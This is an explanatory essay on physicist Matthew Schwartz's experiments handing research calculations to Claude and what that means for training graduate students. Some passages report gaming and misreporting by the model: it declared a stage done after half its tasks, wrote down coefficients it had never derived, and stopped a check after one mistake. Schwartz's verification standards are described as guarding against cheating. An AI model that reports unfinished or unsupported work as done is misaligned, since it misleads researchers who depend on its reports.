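# What scientists should learn if Claude does the technical work

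## Schwartz's essay and the question it raises about training

Once someone has set the question, research in the quantitative sciences involves a lot of technical work, such as calculating, coding, fitting, plotting and searching the literature. Graduate students have traditionally done much of this work and learned their trade by doing it, supervised by a professor who knows roughly what the result should be. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write prose and computer code, can now do much of the same work. In October 2026 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz published an essay about a summer of giving Claude the kind of work he would once have given a student. He admitted that he no longer knows how to train students, which raises the question of what they should learn instead.

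Schwartz works on quantum field theory, the theory of what matter is and how particles interact, and wrote a textbook on it. He has applied machine learning to physics since 2016. He reports that a model saves him time, but he could have done the physics himself and already knew the tools. A beginner might have had a quite different experience with the same model.

### The March essay and its scale

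Six months earlier, on 23 March, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) had described an experiment in treating Claude as a graduate student. Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5, then the current version, through one particle physics calculation using only typed instructions, and had a paper in two weeks. He also found the model sloppy enough that only someone who knew the physics could tell good output from bad. He ended by asking how a model gets from there to a doctorate and what human graduate students are supposed to do now, and wrote that he had no great answers. In the meantime, he advised getting to know the models, including their failures, and considering experimental science, where somebody still has to take the measurement.

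The experiment used the stages of theorists' training in Schwartz's department as its standard. First-year students (G1) mostly take classes. Second-years (G2) start research on a well-defined project with established methods and a clear endpoint, often a follow-up to an earlier paper. The adviser picks the project because it is sure to work. From the third year on (G3+), the problems are open-ended. Students have to choose a direction and decide which approximations matter, and they sometimes discover that the original question was wrong.

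Schwartz rated the models on the same scale. In his judgment, they reached G1 around August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 could do the coursework for basically any course Harvard offers, and Claude Opus 4.5 was at G2 by December. He expected models to reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoc in about a year "by blunt extrapolation", and gave the date as March 2027.

The forecast is fragile, and Schwartz did not claim otherwise. It rests on two data points four months apart, and the second comes mostly from one project, which he chose because he was confident he could do it himself. The levels aren't evenly spaced either. A G2 project is longer and messier than coursework, but someone else has still decided where it ends. At G3+ the student has to decide that too, and it is hard to see how the speed of progress from coursework to G2 could predict the speed of progress from G2 to G3+. Schwartz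 thought the missing ingredient was what he called taste, a sense of which untried directions will be fruitful.

### From student to "Claude-shaped" problems

Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, asks why academic scientists often feel a disconnect when they try models in their own work, even though models are solving longstanding problems. He explains this with a term from physics, "impedance mismatch". DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, explains that two systems can each work well and still fit together badly, so that most of the energy put into one never reaches the other. Similarly, scientists want one thing from a model and the model is good at another, so effort is lost.

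He had felt this himself in the winter. The collaboration produced a paper, but he had to correct Claude's prose sentence by sentence and repeatedly steer it away from dead ends and side issues. He then looked for problems that suited the model he had, rather than waiting for one that behaves more like a student.

According to Zinner (2026), in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, Claude had broad knowledge, coded fluently, was up to date in mathematics and statistics, and could get through papers and their appendices very quickly. Schwartz found it no help on deep conceptual questions. A "Claude-shaped problem" is one that draws on those strengths without requiring deep conceptual insight. The typical case is a calculation that has held up one field for years because nobody in the field has heard of a method that mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists already have.

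This description of the model is more useful than ranking it at some student level, because no real student knows the literature of a dozen disciplines and is at a loss over a conceptual question in one of them. It also changes what the human needs to be good at. In December Schwartz could check every step because the problem was his own. He then looked for problems suited to Claude in population genetics, linguistics, economics and ecology (where he and Claude tested a theory of how tree species come and go in a forest), and he often could not tell whether an answer in those fields was worth having.

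### Agents, harnesses and BootLoops

The summer's work used a toolkit called BootLoops, which Schwartz built with Claude and released on 1 October. Understanding it requires two terms, agent and harness. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, see it crash and try again, whereas a chatbot just hands the program over. A harness is the software and instructions someone uses to operate a model. Claude Code, which Schwartz used in December, is a harness that gives Claude access to files and a command line. He thought switching to it from a chat window made a bigger difference than anything else he tried.

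*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a harness of the same name for exact calculation. It contains a pool of programs, a documentation page for each, and plain instruction files covering what each tool does, when to use it and how to test its answer. Some of the programs are public codes that Schwartz and Claude adopted or translated. Most are new, including roughly a hundred for particle physics alone, and many of those implement methods that had existed only in published papers. Any agentic model can use the toolkit. When a problem needs an operation that the toolkit lacks, the model writes a routine, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the pool, so improvements accumulate in the toolkit while the model stays the same.

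The programs do four kinds of job. They find exact formulas for Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict what comes out of a particle collision. They compute how strongly data support one statistical model over another. They list every possible case of a finite problem, with a proof that none is missing. And they redo ordinary computer arithmetic with a guaranteed margin of error at each step. For example, the hundredth term of a standard test sequence is very nearly 6, but a program working to 16 digits returns 100 with no sign of an error. The BootLoops routine raises its precision until it can guarantee the digits, and returns no answer if it can't.

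Particle physicists' tools can be useful to biologists because both fields compute integrals of the same form, which also appears in a simple coin problem. Suppose ten tosses give eight heads. A fair coin produces that particular run of tosses with probability 1/1024. If the coin has an unknown bias x, and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability is the integral of x⁸(1 − x)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/495. The ratio, about 2.1, is weak evidence that the coin is biased. The integrand is the product of two polynomials, x and 1 − x, each raised to the number of times its outcome occurred. A Feynman integral has the same form, with polynomials that come from the diagram of the collision and exponents that come partly from its lines. Comparing two possible family trees for four species also involves integrals of this form, but with longer polynomials and five variables. Biologists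 usually estimate such integrals by random sampling, which leaves noise in the answer. For small trees and simple models of mutation, the physicists' methods give an exact fraction.

The division of labour is strict. Claude plans the calculation and chooses, writes and runs the programs, but "the programs compute every number and symbol", as Schwartz puts it. He accepts a formula for a Feynman integral only if it agrees to at least thirty digits with a separate numerical calculation. The human sets "the targets and the standards", which is demanding work. BootLoops is best suited to calculations with a clear target and an exact standard for checking the result. According to DeepTech, some of the summer's projects went beyond exact integrals into looser kinds of work suited to Claude, where results can't be checked to thirty digits.

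### Interests, unfinished manuscripts and press coverage

Both essays are guest posts on the website of Anthropic, which sells Claude. *Vibe physics* was one of two pieces that launched the company's science blog, and Schwartz has since been a visiting researcher at Anthropic. Zinner notes that BootLoops is Schwartz's project, not the company's. But Schwartz worked as a paid contractor for Anthropic on a related project, a system that reruns the published code behind economics articles. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) disclose this in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* and add that the company does not endorse the results.

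None of this makes the essays wrong, but it does affect which claims readers can accept on his word alone. His complaints about Claude don't obviously benefit Anthropic, so they are fairly easy to believe. His estimates of how much faster he works and how close the models are to a PhD suit the company's interests, and need support from people with no tie to it.

Over three months, Schwartz and 19 collaborators sifted about 400 candidate problems and produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields. DeepTech's headline describes him as sweeping through 36 hard problems, and the article calls the manuscripts finished. Zinner reports, more carefully, that all 36 are still being explored and verified. Until that work is done, the number shows how much one professor can start in a summer with Claude, but not how much of it will hold up or matter to the 18 fields.

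DeepTech focused on Schwartz's method and presented it as a framework that other scientists could copy. Zinner's article in the newsletter Future Shock, which shares a byline with a program called Beacon Bot, focused on the students. Both rely mainly on Schwartz's own account.

### What happens to the first research project

The coverage took its theme from two of Schwartz's remarks. He admitted, "I still don't know how to train graduate students." He had been saying something similar since March, and by October he felt it more acutely. He also said that two years ago he would have recommended a course for engineers in Python, the programming language scientists use most, but that he now thinks it unnecessary. The headline of Goodtech's French trade article, *Cessez d'apprendre Python* ("Stop learning Python"), goes well beyond what he said.

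The remarks raise different problems. A programming course teaches a skill, and if a model supplies that skill on demand, there is at least a case for dropping the course. That leaves open whether someone who cannot write a program can check one. The remark about graduate students is harder to act on, because a research apprenticeship involves more than learning skills.

At the start of the summer, Schwartz asked Claude to collect methods from several of his own papers and from related work, write any missing code, and reproduce the published results. Some of the methods were spread across four programming languages, and others had no published code. This is a typical first job for a student in his field. Zinner reports that Claude reproduced the results of one of his papers in about twenty minutes, though his own code had taken him weeks to write, and that it pointed out a better algorithm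 he hadn't known about.

That settles how to get results, but results were never the main reason for giving such work to a student. In the March essay, Schwartz wrote that G2 projects let students learn the techniques, make mistakes in a controlled setting and build confidence. He called this sort of grunt work "one of the main mechanisms by which grad students learn", and in the same sentence said it was a relief to hand it to Claude.

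Schwartz's estimates show how the incentives have changed. He thought the March project would have taken him three to five months alone and one to two years with a second-year student. An adviser who gave a student such a project accepted that it would take roughly two to eight times as long, in return for a better-trained student. With Claude, he finished it in two weeks, so the student would take 26 to 52 times as long. These are one man's guesses after the fact, and they don't account for the fact that most of the hours in a student's year are the student's, not the adviser's. Even so, a change of that size would be hard for an adviser or funder to ignore.

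The worry is that advisers will hand out fewer first projects because models now do them far faster. Students acquire judgment, the ability to decide whether a result is right, whether it matters and what to do next, largely by working through these projects. Research will still need people with judgment, so unless students can get it some other way, there will be a shortage. It will not show for some years, because today's professors were trained the old way.

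The argument depends mostly on its opening premise, and the evidence for that premise here is an experienced teacher's impression. Zinner gives some reason to doubt it. Weeks of coding had not led Schwartz to the better algorithm, though they may well have taught him other things about the calculation, and his account cannot separate what he learned from the labour that went with it. He also gained at least one new piece of judgment over the summer without doing the calculations himself. Claude's estimates of how long a job would take were unreliable, so he learned to judge for himself when to let it run and when to push it towards a better method. This is somewhat encouraging, but he had decades of experience doing calculations by hand, which a second-year student would not have.

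It is clearer what the student would be training for. Schwartz's account of the summer leaves people with three jobs. Someone has to choose the problem, because Claude leaned towards old, much-cited debates when left to look for one. Someone from the field has to guide the work, because in almost every project outside physics the result was technically correct but of little interest until an expert redirected it. And someone has to judge the results. When Claude announced a wonderful result in physics, Schwartz could see that it often wasn't one, but he couldn't do this in other fields. A scientist might be good at one of these jobs and poor at the others, and there is no reason to expect the same training to serve all three, so each needs testing separately. All three depend on a more mundane decision that Schwartz had to make every day about what to hand to the model.

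## Deciding which technical work to give the model

Schwartz's experiment of December 2025 shows unusually clearly how a scientist divides a project with a model, because Claude had to do all of the technical work and Schwartz could only type instructions. He could not edit a file or paste in a calculation of his own, though he could paste in work by two rival models, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, if he had obtained it through typed instructions too. Everything he contributed therefore had to go into a prompt, so his account of the prompts shows fairly exactly what Claude could not supply.

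### The C-parameter calculation

When an electron collides with its antiparticle, the positron, at high energy, a spray of new particles flies out. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray. It is 0 if all the particles fly out along one line and 1 if they fly out evenly in every direction. Experiments have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. Physicists predict these frequencies using quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. The exact calculation is too hard, so they start with a rough answer and add corrections, each normally smaller than the one before.

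This stops working near C = 3/4. Three particles always fly out in a plane, so C cannot exceed 3/4 without at least a fourth particle. The predicted curve therefore has a kink at 3/4, which physicists call the Sudakov shoulder. Close to it, the corrections contain powers of a logarithm that grows without limit as C approaches 3/4, so successive corrections no longer shrink and the prediction becomes meaningless. Resummation fixes this by finding the pattern in the largest terms and adding them all up, to infinite order. Nobody had carefully worked this through for the C-parameter, but physicists understood in principle how to do it, and Schwartz was confident that he could.

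### From one prompt to 102 tasks

He first asked for everything in one prompt, which specified the quantity, the accuracy, the derivation he wanted, the simulation to compare it with and the final plot. Every leading model failed, even though the prompt was more exact than the instructions many students get.

He then asked Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 for a plan each, had the models merge the best parts, and had Claude break the result into 102 detailed tasks in seven stages. The early stages covered the possible energies and directions of the particles and the derivation of the main formula. The later ones covered the resummation, its connection to the ordinary prediction away from the kink, and the write-up. Claude did each task separately, wrote each result in its own file, and also wrote a summary of each stage. It read its previous summary before starting a new task. Schwartz chose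 this arrangement because models lose track of long projects and do better with results they can look up than with those they have to keep in a running conversation.

Each stage took 15 to 35 minutes, and all seven took about two and a half hours. Even so, Schwartz couldn't leave Claude to work through the list alone. It declared the first stage complete after 7 of its 14 tasks. In the second, it crashed halfway through a task and lost its place. He then told it to do one task at a time and let him read each summary before continuing. He also held back the numerical work, which he expected to need more supervision. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

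The draft looked finished but contained serious errors, and getting the results right took about another week. The whole project took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. It used over 40 hours of computing on Schwartz's own machine and 36 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The time was spent differently than in an ordinary project. Claude ran standard tests of the result in about five minutes each, though Schwartz had to name them. He thought a student who didn't know the tests might need two weeks. He spent hours making sure that the paper's central formula was the problem, and the instruction that fixed it was two sentences long.

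Schwartz said the project accelerated his own research tenfold. He estimated that it would have taken him three to five months alone, which implies a factor of about six to eleven, but nobody repeated the project without Claude to check that estimate.

After the experiment he dropped the rule and took back some of the work. By March he was using models in all of his research and hadn't compiled a program himself in months. But he was writing his own papers again, because he enjoys it and it helps him think. So a researcher may have good reason to keep a task that the model can do.

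### Reproductions and the thirty integrals

The next model to change his practice was Claude Fable 5, released in the summer of 2026. According to DeepTech, Schwartz wanted to find out whether its skill at cybersecurity would carry over to scientific computing. He began by having it reproduce published calculations, including the paper that took Claude about twenty minutes instead of his own weeks of coding. This was a sensible first job because he could immediately compare the output with published numbers and learn what the new model could do before he relied on it for anything unknown. Claude also found the better algorithm, which he would not have thought to ask for.

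He then gave it scattering amplitudes, the quantities physicists use to predict the outcome of a particle collision. The hard part is computing the Feynman integrals they contain, and computing just one of the hardest can earn someone a doctorate. Over the past twenty years physicists have developed a method called the bootstrap, which avoids doing these integrals directly. They write down a general form for the answer, with many unknown coefficients, and use physical requirements to rule out possibilities until one is left. In realistic theories the requirements often leave more than one possibility. Physicists then compute the integral at a few points to very high precision, sometimes a thousand digits, and use those values to fix the remaining coefficients.

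To see why so many digits are necessary, suppose a value has the form a + bπ² + c ln 2, where a, b and c are whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. There are about eight billion such combinations, and almost any number of modest size is within a few millionths of one of them. A match to five decimal places is therefore no evidence that a combination is the right one, but a match to thirty practically rules out coincidence.

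This work suited a model because it draws on mathematics, physics and computer science that hardly anyone knows in full, it needs a lot of code, and anyone can check the answer by running two scripts and comparing digits. Left to itself, though, Claude stayed with integrals whose answers contain only logarithms and closely related functions, and other people had already done the easy ones. Schwartz pushed it towards integrals that need elliptic functions, which are related to the arc length of an ellipse. Physicists had solved very few of those completely, and as far as he knew nobody had solved one purely by bootstrap. Within a few weeks he and Claude had solved 30, of which 15 were known results obtained by a new route and 15 had never been computed before. The known results were useful too, because they showed that the method gave correct answers before anyone had to trust it on the new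 ones.

Schwartz defined success explicitly. An integral counts as solved only if its complete formula is known and a short Python program can evaluate it to any precision on an ordinary laptop. DeepTech reports that he set this standard to keep a model from cheating.

The rule in BootLoops that programs compute every number serves the same purpose. In December Claude did much of the algebra itself, in text, and could write down a coefficient that it had never derived. With BootLoops it can still choose the wrong program or write a faulty one. The toolkit, as Schwartz describes it, therefore includes programs that only check the output of the others, for example by repeating a step with code that shares nothing with the original. The rule gives strong protection, but only for work that ends in a number or a formula, so it can't be applied to a literature review or a paper's argument.

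### Conditions for handing work over

These cases suggest when a researcher can safely hand technical work to a model. Someone must be able to state the desired result. A method for getting it must already exist, even if only in another field or in a paper without code. And there must be a test, independent of the model, that shows whether the answer is right. Anthropic's guide to long scientific runs similarly recommends a plan, a progress file, clear rules and a "test oracle", meaning a trusted source of correct answers. Its example is a program that simulates the early universe, for which the oracle is an existing program that does the same job.

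The economics project by Schwartz and colleagues shows how human work increases as the test gets weaker. For 4,452 articles in five leading journals, their system first reruns the published code, with the published numbers as the test. It then looks for a better way to do the same calculation, with the old result as the test. In 496 articles it made a calculation more than ten times faster at similar or greater accuracy, which anyone can confirm by running both versions. Finally, it developed extensions of the original analysis for 923 articles. An extension has no published number to match, so an economist has to read it and decide whether it is sound.

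Even the rerun leaves people with discrepancies to investigate. The system flagged them in 3,460 articles or their appendices, more than three quarters of the total. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the mistake is in the article, in the files its authors published or in the rerun.

Stating a goal takes more than describing the final result. The one-shot prompt of December described the final paper well, but it gave Claude no intermediate results to aim for, and Schwartz found that the model could only manage small steps and soon lost direction. It also stopped too early. When asked to look for mistakes, it would find one and treat the job as done. The harness partly determines when an agent stops. According to *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, Claude Code runs until the model judges the problem solved, while OpenAI's Codex often stops after a certain time. The work may be incomplete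 in either case, and a numbered list of tasks or a required number of digits gives the researcher a way to check.

When no existing method fits a problem, a model may use one that only looks right. Claude copied the faulty central formula in the December paper from a different physical system without adapting it. This kind of mistake is hard to notice from outside because Claude also borrows formulas when it succeeds at tasks that suit it. In those cases, someone has shown that the formula applies. Without a test, the researcher has to check every step by hand, which can use up the time saved by giving Claude the work.

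Researchers also have to decide whether to wait for long calculations, and Claude's own forecasts are a poor guide. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes tests in which Claude Fable overestimated how long tasks would take it by a factor of three, and another model, Sol, by a factor of seven. The forecasts were worst for short tasks and became realistic only for jobs of several hours, so a researcher who believed them would put off work that takes minutes.

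How long a program will run is separate from how long the agent will work, and a slow program may need replacing. Schwartz gives an example from a statistical calculation in BootLoops. Interval arithmetic, the method behind the toolkit's guaranteed error margins, carries a lower and an upper bound through every step, but it doesn't account for the same quantity appearing twice. If x lies between 1 and 2, it places x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is exactly 0. In a long product with one parameter in every factor, the bounds became too wide to be useful, and running the program longer would not have narrowed them. The calculation needed a new routine, which went into the toolkit. For another kind of calculation, the toolkit has a program that predicts how much memory a job will need before it starts. Both depend on someone asking, before or during a run, whether the current method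 can finish.

### Nine loops, black holes and uneven success

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, publicly challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field using computing that an ordinary academic could afford. One of his examples was a scattering amplitude for six particles in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles. Physicists use it to test methods. They calculate amplitudes by adding corrections called loops, and each loop multiplies the work, so most calculations stop at two or three. In this theory, a team led by Lance Dixon of Stanford had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, and von Hippel's challenge was to reach nine.

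In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a problem that was hard because of the computing. He thought he could judge how difficult a computation would be, whereas nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody has found it. At the end of the month, two physicists at Anthropic told him that they had the answer. The journalist 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, reports that they gave Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, a single sentence describing the problem. After that, they only asked for a progress report every few hours. Claude ran for several days and did the calculation by two independent routes, at roughly $1,000 to $2,000 each. The two results agreed on all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients, and Dixon verified the result independently.

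In December, eight months earlier, a much longer prompt had got Schwartz nothing usable, and he had needed 102 tasks. But the model, the harness and the type of problem had all changed since then, so we can't tell from these two cases how much each change contributed to the difference. The type of problem probably mattered a lot. Von Hippel wrote in *It Got to My Field* (2026), on his blog 4gravitons, that the nine-loop calculation had a clear recipe, which physicists had refined over several papers. He had expected it to need either enormous computing power or a new technique, but it needed neither. Another group got most of the same result at around the same time with much less help from AI.

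Von Hippel disclosed that Anthropic paid him for his essay, and he had not looked at the logs of the run. But he pointed out that other scientists can try similar problems with the same model, so any exaggeration would soon be discovered. He noted that at least 90 percent of the computing cost went on the language model rather than the calculation itself. A person who could write the code would have needed perhaps a tenth of the computing. The rest of the money replaced that person's skill and time, which is a very good price for a theorist with a small grant.

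Von Hippel's comparison with mathematics suggests that a method doesn't always have to exist beforehand. OpenAI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, at a cost he put at $15 million. Models can evidently find new methods as well as follow old ones, so whether most scientists need an existing method depends on their budget. About a thousand dollars may pay for carrying out a difficult known method, but scientists would be unwise to count on it paying for a new one.

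The range of technical work a model can do keeps changing. According to Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 solved both problems by mid-November. One concerns the temperature of the Hawking–Page transition, at which hot gas gives way to a black hole in a certain kind of model universe. The other concerns the modular bootstrap, which uses consistency requirements to work out which quantum theories, including possible theories of gravity, can exist. Because these were open problems, physicists had already stated what they wanted to know. The results are weaker evidence of how a model would do with a question that is still vague.

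Success also varies a lot between tasks that look equally technical. Schwartz reports that in the December project, Claude ran an old simulation program very well but struggled with simple factors of 2 and histogram bins. It reliably set up integrals and combined results from several papers, but kept reverting from an unusual convention to the textbook one, even after writing the unusual one down. It also produced working code for plots, but couldn't turn a guide to the resummation into a correct program because it simplified the formula to resemble other examples. Newer models may have different weaknesses. A scientist shouldn't assume that success at one kind of coding or analysis carries over to another.

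### What the researcher needs to be able to do

Delegating well seems to depend more on understanding the problem than on being able to program. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and concluded that success depended on how well people understood the problem, not on whether they had trained in coding. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The data are also observational, and people who understand their problems well may set better ones. Still, the conclusion agrees with the December project, where Schwartz's decisive contributions were about physics and none required him to write code.

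Breaking a problem into parts is the most obvious skill here, but it may not remain a human one for long. The models drafted the list of 102 tasks, and nobody drew up a list for the nine-loop run. Schwartz contributed an understanding of the tasks' order and dependencies. He knew that the numerical work would cause trouble and should wait, and he noticed when Claude skipped tasks. A student could practise this by criticising a model's plan before running it, asking which step everything else rests on and which result could be tested early. The central formula in the December paper would have been a good answer to both questions.

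Specifying a result is likely to stay useful for longer, because even a much better model needs information about what would satisfy the person asking. "Compute this integral" allows a rough number, a formula that works only in a special case, or an untested formula, while Schwartz's standard for a solved integral leaves almost no room for such answers. Writing such a standard takes knowledge of the subject, since the researcher has to know how precise the answer must be and what a wrong answer could look like. This is much harder in fields without exact answers. An ecologist can ask for a model that fits the census data, but many models will fit, some for bad reasons.

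Knowledge of a model's current limits goes out of date fastest. Anyone who concluded from Schwartz's failed prompt in December that a model cannot do a long calculation from one instruction would have been wrong by August. It would also be a mistake to read about nine loops and expect the same from a problem without a recipe. The best way to avoid both mistakes is probably to adopt Schwartz's own habit. When a new model comes out, a researcher can spend twenty minutes with an old paper, giving the model a few calculations whose answers they already know, including some on which the last model failed, to see where it fails.

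## Choosing a problem worth solving

Schwartz argued in March that scientists will increasingly distinguish themselves by deciding which problems are worth solving. Credit goes to whoever solves a problem as long as problems are hard to solve, but he expects that once everyone has a model that supplies knowledge and technical skill, great work will stand out because of the taste to come up with good ideas. He thinks taste comes from long practice, as it does in carpentry or design.

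He doesn't think models have it yet, although he finds them "profoundly creative". They produce plenty of ideas but can't tell which will be fruitful before trying them. His opinion had not changed much by October, when, according to DeepTech, he wrote that Claude and GPT are good at science but not scientists.

This argument rests partly on a standard idea from economics, that when one ingredient of research becomes abundant, progress depends more on whatever is still scarce. But laboratory time, data and money are scarce as well as taste, and in many fields they may hold research back more. The argument also doesn't show that models will continue to lack taste. Schwartz's own forecast is that they will soon match someone who has finished a PhD, and most people with a PhD have had to choose at least one problem.

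Taste also combines judging whether an idea will work with judging whether it would matter if it did. An experienced physicist probably does both at once. But a calculation can succeed and interest nobody, and a model could become good at predicting which ideas will work while remaining poor at judging which ones matter.

### The convex hull of existing knowledge

Schwartz sees the biggest opportunity in carrying methods from one field to another. In the BootLoops paper, he compares what humanity already knows to a set of points, and this kind of work to filling in their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. If the points are pins in a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Combining one field's method with another field's question gives a point inside the band, so Schwartz expects the work to fill in that area rather than push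 the band outwards. Few people know both sides of such a combination, whereas a model has been trained on text about all of them. He calls the potential "tremendous and largely underutilized". Anthropic funded the project the paper describes but does not endorse it.

Claude found the connection that led to most of the summer's work. According to DeepTech, Schwartz knew that the integrals of particle physics also appear in cosmology and string theory, but Claude pointed out their link to statistics and biology.

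The space of possible problems is large. If each of the 18 fields in Schwartz's summer had just ten methods that other fields could use and ten open questions, pairing every method with every question from another field would give 18 × 17 × 100, or 30,600, combinations. The 400 or so candidates that he and his collaborators sifted would be just over 1 percent of them. Most pairings make no sense, but real fields have far more than ten methods and ten questions.

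Many connections can be correct without being important. BootLoops can often settle whether a method applies to a problem, because that is a mathematical question. But whether the answer matters depends on what people in the field already believe and what they would do differently if they knew it. That is why experts had to redirect Schwartz's forest and genetics projects.

Taste that was good enough when ideas arrived a few at a time may also be much too weak when a model proposes hundreds of correct results. As an invented example, suppose a model finds 1,000 correct connections, of which 20 matter. A scientist with good taste recognises 16 of the 20, but is wrongly impressed by one in ten of the rest. She ends up with 114 projects, and 98 of them aren't worth doing. For half of her projects to be worthwhile, she would have to be wrongly impressed by only about one in sixty.

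Journals and archives have the same problem. Torres (2026), in *No. 028* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, reports that the preprint server arXiv now limits each person to two submissions a month. It received about 40,400 submissions in September 2026, compared with 9,900 in the same month ten years earlier. If Schwartz submitted all 36 of the summer's manuscripts himself, he would need a year and a half. In March he had predicted that models would lead scientists to work on harder problems, "quality, not quantity", and said he saw no reason to write a paper every two weeks. Producing 36 manuscripts in three months doesn't fit that prediction very well, even with 19 collaborators, though some of the problems were certainly hard.

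### Claude's preference for famous debates

The papers that accompany BootLoops fit Zinner's report that Claude leans towards old, much-cited debates when it looks for problems. They include studies of who wrote the Federalist Papers, Shakespeare and the Bible, of how oxygen built up in the Earth's early atmosphere, and of the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book that nobody can read. But the list of papers doesn't show which topics Claude proposed and which appealed to Schwartz or a collaborator, so it is weak evidence about the model.

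Nobody seems to have tested why Claude does this. One likely reason is that models learn from text, and scientists have written far more about famous problems than obscure ones. Citations are also the easiest sign of importance to find in the literature. In *Free the PhD*, the life scientist pracheeac similarly argues that because biologists have studied the same organisms and pathways over and over, a model trained on their results learns those parts of biology well and "the rest barely at all".

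How much harm it does to choose a famous problem depends on the field. In mathematics, a famous conjecture is usually precise, so a proof settles it however long people have argued. In an empirical science, a famous debate may have stayed open because its terms are vague, or people may still cite it after most of them have made up their minds, when an exact answer comes too late to change many people's views. Famous problems also attract more competition, particularly if every group asks the same model what to work on.

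A scientist can correct for some of this by changing what she asks. She could ask which calculations people in a field avoid or approximate, and what decision each would affect, rather than asking for important open problems. She could also ask what has been published on a debate in the last three years, and by whom, to see whether anyone is still waiting for the answer. These requests won't give the model taste in problems, but she can check its answers.

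### Can models tell which ideas will succeed?

The best experimental support for Schwartz comes from research on language models. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had experts in that field rate research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from a human expert or a model, spent over 100 hours on it and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

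The model's scores fell significantly more than the human scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. This is roughly what Schwartz's account would predict, since the model's ideas looked original but turned out less well when someone pursued them. However, the model was from mid-2024, and the ideas came from one field where projects are short.

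The experiment also gives some reason to doubt human taste. People with experience produced better ideas than the model did, but the first set of reviewers, who were experts judging the ideas on paper, had preferred ones that turned out worse.

Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues tested the forecasting part of taste more directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a program that looked up related papers. They then tested it on 1,585 other pairs, all from papers published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. On pairs about language processing, it was right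 64.4 percent of the time, while 25 experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance. The model scored 77 percent on the full test set and 63.6 percent on unpublished ideas.

So a model can learn to forecast, at least in a field with thousands of past results to train on. Ordinary models did no better than chance on the same test, even with the look-up program, which may be why Schwartz sees so little sign of taste in the ones he uses. If training on past outcomes is all they lack, his claim that models can't sense a fruitful path may not hold for long. But the test only required predicting which method would score higher on a benchmark, not judging whether the benchmark measured anything worth improving.

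It is harder to test whether an idea matters, because there is no score to predict. Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026) summarises one attempt by Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn. Their system, SciMuse, combines a language model with a map of the concepts in 58 million papers to suggest ideas suited to a particular researcher. More than 100 leaders of research groups rated over 4,400 of these ideas and found about a quarter interesting. That is more than Schwartz's complaints would suggest, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many of a colleague's suggestions the same people would have found interesting. They also rated the ideas before anyone had tried them, and the work by Si and colleagues shows how unreliable such ratings can be.

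Some ideas from models have succeeded in the laboratory. Schwartz himself cites Robin, a system of several agents built at the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin searched the literature, formed a hypothesis, designed experiments, analysed the data and proposed a drug for a common cause of blindness. Later experiments supported the proposal. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models have no sense of direction. But one success does not show how many poor proposals a system makes for each good one, and nobody has to argue that treating a disease is important.

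### Solving problems and posing them

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had worked through about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. This is an extraordinary result, but the model did not choose the problems. It received them already stated, just as Claude received the nine-loop calculation from von Hippel's challenge. The release therefore shows how well a model can solve problems posed by others, but gives little evidence of whether it could have posed them itself.

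It does suggest that part of taste may become less valuable. The model made progress on about 9 percent of the list. A mathematician who can attempt only a few problems in a decade has to guess which ones can be solved, and a wrong guess can waste years. OpenAI could try every problem, so it did not need to guess. In that situation, a sense of which path will be fruitful saves little besides computing, though it still matters which problems go on the list.

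In the March essay, Schwartz criticized a careless version of this approach, in which autonomous "AI scientists" run hundreds or thousands of trials and then define the best one as interesting. A list of stated problems avoids this, since people had a reason to want each answer before the run began. Scientists who let a model look for problems can make the same mistake, so it would help them to write down, before running each candidate, who would care about the answer and why.

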